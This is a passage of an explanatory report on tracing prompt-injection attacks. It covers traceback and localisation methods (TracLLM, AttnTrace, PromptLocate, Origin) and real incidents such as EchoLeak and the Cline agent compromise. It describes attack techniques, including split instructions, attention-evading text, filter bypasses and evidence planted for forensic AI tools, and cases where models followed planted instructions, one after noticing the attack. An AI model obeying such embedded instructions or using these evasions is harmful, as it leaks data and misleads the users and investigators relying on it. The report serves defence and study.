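Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. First, the bad answer must appear exactly when all of a certain set of passages are present, or exactly when at least one of them is. Second, the investigator must ask for at least as many passages as the set contains. Real models are less regular. For example, an attack might work with either passages A and B together or passage C alone. The researchers tested TracLLM against 13 known attacks, but none designed to evade it.

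Asking a language model which passages led to the answer takes much less computation. On one set of documents, GPT-4o found 60% of the malicious passages this way. When the attacker also wrote the text to influence the citations, the share fell to 36%.

### AttnTrace reads the model's attention weights

Much of the same team later built a faster method, described in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). It uses attention weights, which measure how strongly one token influences another. The method gives a model the context together with the bad answer, then measures the attention weights from the answer's tokens to each token in the context.

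Averaging the weights over a whole passage works poorly because a few tokens, often punctuation marks, carry most of the useful signal. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Passages that could each cause the answer also pose a problem, as A and B did, because they share the attention and each looks less important than it is. AttnTrace therefore takes 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and adds up a passage's scores over the samples that include it. Some samples will contain A without B, so A's influence shows more clearly.

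AttnTrace needs a model's internal numbers, but they can come from a different model than the one the attacker deceived. In tests, it used Llama 3.1 8B to trace answers from commercial models. With three planted instructions per document, it found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's bad answers. The planted text in these tests contained the false answer itself, which probably made the connection easier to find. A model with a different attention pattern might be a worse substitute when the connection is less direct.

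In one realistic example, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of an 18,350-word scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to reviewers' AI tools. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the instruction first, in 36 seconds. The job candidate's CV would be similar, because a favourable score contains no distinctive text to search for.

Wang and colleagues also tested AttnTrace against attackers who knew how it worked. In one test, the attacker had full access to the model and used automated optimisation to find text that would cause the false answer while drawing little of the model's attention. The best versions caused the false answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace identified the planted text every time. It seems hard for text to strongly affect an answer without drawing the model's attention.

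Another attacker split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the document. When AttnTrace reported five passages, it found 77% to 87% of the malicious ones. When it reported ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the passages it reported were harmless. An investigator who suspects a split attack would therefore have to read more harmless text to find more of the pieces.

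### PromptLocate looks for the planted instruction

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a text already known to be contaminated and tries to mark exactly which words the attacker added, without needing the model's answer. These words may include an instruction and the material needed to carry it out, such as an order to send a message and the wording of that message.

PromptLocate first divides each sentence wherever two neighbouring words have very different embeddings, which tends to separate the attacker's words from the rest. It then checks the segments with a version of DataSentinel, the secret-string filter. Individual segments often contain too little of an instruction to set off this detector. Even after being retrained on segments, it missed 63% of the contaminated ones when it examined them separately.

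PromptLocate therefore searches for the shortest opening stretch of the text that makes the detector raise an alarm. The last segment of that stretch probably contains part of the instruction. A binary search halves the range after each check, so searching 64 segments takes about six checks. PromptLocate then removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector raises no alarm on the remaining text.

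The last step looks for the attacker's other material, which normally follows the instruction. A small language model calculates

log *P*(later text | earlier text) − log *P*(later text | earlier text and suspect segments)

If the result is positive, the suspect segments make the later text less likely, which suggests that they don't belong there.

On a set of short tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, PromptLocate found at least 95% of the attacker's words, and at least 95% of the words it marked were the attacker's. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the share of the attacker's words it found ranged from 73% in the Slack setting to 96% in the banking setting. Even in the Slack setting, removing the marked words cut the attack success rate from 92% to 5%, so PromptLocate had evidently found the words that made the attacks work.

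Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks against PromptLocate's individual steps. PromptLocate scored 0.86 to 0.96 on these attacks, compared with 0.97 on the original attack, where 1 means the marked words match the attacker's words perfectly. The changes also made the attacks less effective, so a better attacker might do more damage. An attack that gets past the detector also gets past PromptLocate, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually beat DataSentinel.

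PromptLocate is unlikely to find false information that contains no instruction, such as a wrong account number in a supplier's file. It may also perform poorly on long documents, as DataSentinel does. When Wang and colleagues ran PromptLocate on documents averaging about 11,000 words, 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless.

The table gives results from the main tests. PromptLocate's figures count words and the others count passages, so they are not directly comparable.

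| Method and test | What it needs | Planted text found | Reported text that was planted | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM, long documents | The bad answer, and the attacked model's probabilities or new answers from it | 77–84% | 94–98% | 6–11 minutes |
| TracLLM, 50 retrieved passages | The same | 79–89% | 78–89% | 1.6–2.4 minutes |
| AttnTrace, long documents | The bad answer, and the weights of the attacked model or a substitute | 78–85% | 96–99% | 19–44 seconds |
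| AttnTrace, 50 retrieved passages | The same | 89–96% | 89–96% | 6–9 seconds |
| PromptLocate, short tasks | A text known to be contaminated, and its own detector | 95–100% | 95–100% | About 11 seconds |
| PromptLocate, AgentDojo | The same | 73–96% | 86–98% | Not reported |

AttnTrace looks like the best of the three when an investigator has the saved context and knows which answer was bad. But one researcher, Jinyuan Jia, co-wrote all three papers, and each team designed its own tests, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

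### Tracing an attack through a whole application

These methods examine one context, but an investigator may also need to know how the hostile text got into it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents a tool called Origin that looks for the entry point, the program's function call that first brought in the malicious content.

One example is an incident with GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that writes research summaries. A user reports a summary with false information. From the log, an analyst can see that the agent searched the web and consulted a collection of documents, and can rule out the web pages as the source. But the log doesn't record which function calls loaded the documents. The program contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and the analyst can use the log to rule out only 377. Checking the other 1,518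 by hand would take hours.

Origin connects the log's description of what the agent did with the program's code:

1. It traces how data from every such call can move through the program.
2. Developers label the functions that exchange data with outside sources, such as web pages, or inside ones, such as the agent's memory. In the tests, 2% to 9% of functions needed labels.
3. Origin uses these labels and a set of rules to sort functions by their role, such as recalling stored information or assembling a prompt.
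4. The analyst asks which data could have passed from one role to another, then asks about particular variables in the much smaller result.

Cai and colleagues tested this on eight attack incidents in five open-source applications. In all eight, an analyst using Origin identified the correct entry point as the only candidate. The first question cut the network of variables to between 6% and 36% of its original size. Preparing an application took less than two minutes, and questions took under a tenth of a second on average.

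They also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end points and checked whether the tools could connect them. Two failed in all eight cases, and the third succeeded only once, by a looser standard. Eight incidents are too few to establish a reliable success rate. Origin also missed many functions when sorting them by role, finding only 71% to 88% of those that belonged in each one, depending on the application.

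In one incident, similar to the slow attack on an assistant's memory, a program called Quivr stored an attacker's chat message, and the message later affected another user's conversation. The analyst traced the two stages separately, saw that both used the same table of past chats, and concluded that the attack had entered through the chat window.

Origin identifies a place in the code, not the malicious document. If the log recorded which file the call at that place loaded, the user can remove the file. Otherwise, the developers at least learn what to record next time. Once the file is known, TracLLM or AttnTrace could help find the exact passage.

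Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the main steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents in which the model chooses the next step as it runs, because the code alone doesn't show which tool the model chose. The email assistant is one of these agents, so its investigator would depend on the log of tool calls. Origin did handle one application in which the model chose its steps in a loop, because the attack entered before the loop and did its harm after it.

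### Does finding the text show who is responsible?

A high traceback score means that a passage made the output more likely, but the passage's writer may not have meant any harm. For example, in 2024 Google's AI search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, and Wang and colleagues explain that the source was a joke in an online discussion. Traceback can find the joke even though its writer wasn't attacking anyone.

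The scores also do not measure each passage's share of the blame. A and B each had a Shapley value of 1/2 because either could cause the false answer. If an attacker had planted ten such passages, each would score 1/10, even though any one of them would be enough by itself. The model may also have produced the answer from its training alone. An investigator can test this by running the model with an empty context and checking whether the answer is still likely.

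Jia and colleagues show how traceback can lead to a user account. They took sets of reviews for 30 products and added an attack to each set, split across three reviews. The attack was meant to make an AI summary complain about poor quality. PromptLocate wrongly flagged at most 1% of the clean reviews and missed 2% to 4% of the malicious ones. Ordinary DataSentinel, checking each review separately, missed at least 69% of the malicious reviews.

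These results are a good basis for deciding which reviews to remove, but a weaker one for punishing a customer, because even a 1% error rate would implicate many honest reviewers on a large site. A correctly flagged review also identifies only an account, which someone may have stolen. Similarly, a hostile email may have a forged sender, or may come from a colleague who forwarded it without noticing the instruction. Login records, mail-server logs and payment details are better evidence of who acted.

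The company may share responsibility. If it let the assistant send files to any address, that decision helped a hostile sentence cause a leak. Traceback compares only the passages in the context, so it doesn't score the company's choices.

### When the evidence gives orders to the investigator's AI

Traceback methods run a model on hostile text, but they need only the model's probabilities, attention weights or answers, so they don't have to give it any tools. An investigator who asks an agent to search a suspect's computer takes a larger risk. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that suspects can plant instructions in the files on their own devices before the police seize them.

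The researchers classify such attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve, which technique they use, where in the evidence they place the material, and how they conceal it. Four of the five techniques adapt older ways of obstructing investigators: destroying evidence, hiding it, making it hard to process, and falsifying it. The fifth, injection, makes an investigator's tool perform an action.

Given a note that a file is irrelevant, a person might treat it as a claim to check, while a model might obey it as an instruction. People, models and ordinary software may also see different content, which Breitinger and colleagues call a perception gap. The gap is most dangerous when a model reads something the examiner doesn't see, because the examiner has no reason to question the model's conclusion.

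They demonstrated three attacks on a small open model running on the examiner's computer, connected to Autopsy, a widely available forensic program. Each result comes from a single run:

- **Changing a conclusion.** The evidence contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that they showed a dinosaur. The model could read the note but had no way to view the pictures, and it reported that there were no rhinoceroses. It did mention the note, which would have given an attentive examiner a reason to check.
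- **Writing a false record.** The model saved a statement in the examiner's working folder that the evidence was damaged and unreliable.
- **Contacting an outside address.** The model made a network request that could have warned a suspect about the investigation. Its reasoning shows that it considered the possibility of an attack and then complied anyway.

The last two attacks worked only because the examiner had given the model permission to write files or use the network. The first needed only permission to read. In wider tests, attacks often failed because the model never found the planted note, and larger models followed the note's instructions less often. The researchers didn't test commercial forensic products, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

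Breitinger and colleagues propose several protections. Examiners can disconnect the model from the network, limit it to one case folder and prevent it from overwriting files. Developers can give it a narrow tool for recording findings, so that examiners don't have to attach a general one. The software can mark everything from the seized device as untrusted, and examiners can first check whether their system obeys a harmless test instruction.

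The researchers tested only one protection, letting the model see the photographs, and it defeated the first attack on one of the two models they tried. Restricting permissions would have stopped the other two attacks but not the false conclusion about the photographs, so the researchers advise examiners to treat a model's output as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence.

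## What have real attacks shown about these safeguards?

Real cases confirm that an outsider can get past a commercial assistant's prompt-injection filter, and that limits on an agent's permissions help only if they cover every way to reach something valuable. Public records show little confirmed harm from prompt injection so far. Attacks in which criminals use AI against ordinary computer systems rose sharply in late 2026, and most safeguards built into AI products can't stop them.

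### EchoLeak and Microsoft's injection filter

Microsoft 365 Copilot works much like the email assistant. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in it, which they called EchoLeak, that let a stranger steal data. A single hostile email could make Copilot collect other information the user had access to and put it into a request the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could reach any data in Copilot's context.

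Microsoft had a classifier to detect instructions planted in outside material. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the researchers' email evaded this classifier and also got around a safeguard that removes links. Theft was possible because Copilot had access to private data, read a stranger's text and had a way to send data out. Closing every route to outside addresses would have prevented the theft even though the classifier failed.

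Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the repair in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw there for everyone. But blocking one route of attack doesn't remove the underlying weakness. Gavish (2026) writes about Google's competing assistant in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* and says that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

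No customer is known to have lost data. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not get access to sensitive user data. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but it also has an interest in saying so. Its customers could hardly have checked, because their audit logs don't mark injections that the classifier missed.

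### The attack on Cline's bug-report agent

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort the bug reports and requests that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands on its host machine. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes how a report with a hostile title could take control of the agent.

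The main safeguard was a limit on the agent's permissions. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and it ran on a temporary machine. However, its job shared a store of temporary files with the job that published a new version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the agent could tamper with that store to get the keys for publishing Cline, an indirect route that the maintainers had overlooked.

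The model also failed to resist the attack. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, at 0.5%. When Khan tested it on a copy of the project, it followed the planted instruction every time. The Arena's rate is lower partly because attacks there usually also had to hide their effects from the user. In addition, Cline's software put the stranger's title directly into the agent's instructions, and the request in it was for something coding agents do routinely. A low average rate in a contest is therefore a poor guide to how well a system with a particular weakness will resist attack.

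Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. He tried to reach Cline three more times without an answer, then published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun to replace its keys. But staff deleted the wrong key for npm, the public registry from which developers install the command-line version of Cline. A management page showed no active keys, so they believed they had finished. An anonymous person then told Khan that the stolen keys still worked. He passed this on, and Cline assured him that it had revoked them all.

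On 17 February, someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, but it stayed available for about eight hours. In that time developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity's Likhith (2026).

Several things limited the damage. The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code, and Cline had successfully replaced the keys for its more widely used extension to the VS Code editor. The attacker's restraint mattered most, because the same key could have been used to distribute malware instead of OpenClaw, which is a legitimate program. Cline describes the effect on users as low, which fits what happened on 17 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) argues that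 the severity was as high as it could be, which is the better measure of how far the safeguards had failed.

Cline responded by removing the agent entirely and deciding that any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and be unable to run commands. It stopped using the shared store in jobs that handle publishing keys. It also replaced its long-lived npm keys with a system that links every published version to specific source code. Staff must now test that an old key no longer works, rather than trust a management page.

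### Which records explained the Cline attack

Cline could tell what had changed because it had copies of everything it had published. It used a hash to confirm that the main program in the altered release was identical to the one in the previous release, then compared the other files and found only a new version number and the added installation command. The company also checked every release since December against its source code and found no other unauthorised version.

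Finding out how the attacker got in was harder. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's public build logs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested someone had already tampered with the shared store. Bargury found a hostile bug report from 28 January. Its writer had closed it after about five minutes and changed its title. The report later disappeared from GitHub, but an independent archive of GitHub activity kept a copy. It closely resembled tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project, so the attacker probably found the method there before Khan published it.

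The archive contains the hostile text but not the agent's response, and the attacker's account and scripts are gone. The link between the bug report and the stolen key is therefore inferred from the timing and the similarity of the methods. The link is convincing, but a saved log of the agent's context and commands would have been much better evidence. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a researcher demonstrating a flaw, partly because the same account had tested another company's project that invited such attempts.

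Investigators relied mostly on ordinary records such as build logs, file hashes and a public archive. They did not need an automatic traceback tool, because the hostile text was short and easy to recognise.

### How common are hidden instructions on the web?

Individual cases don't show how often attackers try prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino looked for attempts in 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public web archive. They searched for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed the matches, checking similar ones in groups. They found 12,075 genuine instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

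They found another 3,312 by searching two catalogues of internet-connected machines. The table shows the apparent purpose of all 15,387. Some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions found |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI tools, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keep AI tools from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
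| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these instructions came from the websites' owners, and many were meant more to keep AI systems out than to attack them. Only 13 were attempts to steal data, nine of them by asking for the model's hidden instructions. Another 48 promoted job candidates, much like the applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

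A search of Common Crawl for known prompt-injection phrases returned 27,860 matches, but fewer than half were genuine. The rest included tutorials and articles about prompt injection, which shows how poorly such phrases work as a filter. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, and filters are good at catching copied wording. However, the true variety must be greater, because a search for known phrases misses new wording.

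Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models follow the instructions planted in pages. They took 100 of the instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial ones. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

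Models followed hidden instructions most often, in 3.9% of runs, when they received a page as plain text. Removing the formatting also removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. When models received the raw page with all its code, they followed the instructions in only 0.2% of runs, but about a quarter of the raw-page runs used pages too long for the model to process. The researchers tested only summaries, so their figures don't show how often an agent with tools would do something harmful.

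In April 2026, Google described a scan of Common Crawl that found mostly pranks, attempts to improve a site's position in AI search results, and requests that AI tools stay away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't estimate how common they were, so this could be a rise from a very small number.

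The security company Forcepoint, which sells protection against such threats, reported similar findings. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thinks that templates shared between sites suggest organised tools. This may be right, but site owners also copy text from each other.

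All three searches cover only the public web, so they can't detect a hostile email in a private mailbox or a page that shows planted instructions only to a particular company's agent. An attacker who wanted a contract from the email assistant would have little reason to put the instructions where a public archive would collect them.

### What Anthropic's banned accounts reveal

The company that provides a model holds the records of its misuse. Anthropic has published a study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). About two thirds of the accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to write malware, and 6.5% (about 54 accounts) had used it to help them move between computers inside a network they had already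 broken into.

Anthropic rated a third of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Most of the growth was in harmful activities such as stealing stored passwords and moving through networks. Anthropic concludes that an attacker no longer needs to be highly skilled to manage every stage of an intrusion.

Few others could have conducted this study, which makes it useful but hard to check. Anthropic chose which accounts to ban, devised the risk scores and holds the conversations. The increase might mean that attackers became more dangerous, that Anthropic got better at finding dangerous ones, or both. The study can't include users who were never caught. A ban shows only that Anthropic eventually noticed the account, and some banned users were already inside a victim's network when they asked for help. Victims' records could confirm individual cases,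 though victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally built for security testing that lets AI agents carry out the stages of an intrusion. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), they combine these frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

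No provider's misuse filter can reach the open models. When an attacker buys resold access, the prompts may still pass through the provider's filter, but the provider sees the reseller's account rather than the attacker's. It can't easily follow one person's requests over time, and if it closes the account, the attacker can buy access to another.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave a similar warning a week later. It had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The most prominent of the tools, Artex, was reportedly involved in an October breach of the European Commission. Martin adds that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

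Both agencies say the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, only faster and on a larger scale. The NCSC believes that good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the current tools generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them. CISA recommends measures that even a company that doesn't use AI could need, such as installing updates promptly, limiting what is reachable from the internet and giving each account as few permissions as possible.

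Neither agency has published a count, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise is. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Earlier in November, UK officials said AI was uncovering many more software flaws but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, since attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws more often. But without figures, it is hard to know how much of the rise is new activity and how much is existing attackers changing their tools.

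### Why nobody can calculate a real success rate

Measuring how well a filter performs in use requires knowing how many attacks it faced and how many got through. Companies seldom publish the attacks they block. They may not want to help attackers, and a blocked email rarely seems worth reporting. Public cases are therefore mostly failures, which makes filters look worse than they are.

Unnoticed attacks make safeguards look more effective than they are. In a flaw called ShadowLeak, a hostile email could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's Gmail account to an attacker. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft might have left no trace on the user's computer or in their company's network records, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in August.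 No victims are known, but any victims might have had no way to find out.

No common reporting requirement fills these gaps. The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this doesn't cover an ordinary company whose email assistant leaks a contract. In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices in October for responding to incidents with AI agents. These include reporting, but they are voluntary (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The FBI says it wants to streamline intrusion reporting (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*), which would make reports easier to file but not mandatory.

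Reports would also need a common scale. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated the same flaw 7.5 ("high").

The best-documented cases are also unlikely to be typical. Outsiders could reconstruct the Cline attack because Cline develops its software in public, so anyone can read the build logs, and because an archive had saved the deleted bug report. If a company's private email assistant were attacked in the same way, the evidence would be in the company's own logs, and the public would learn of it only if the company published them.
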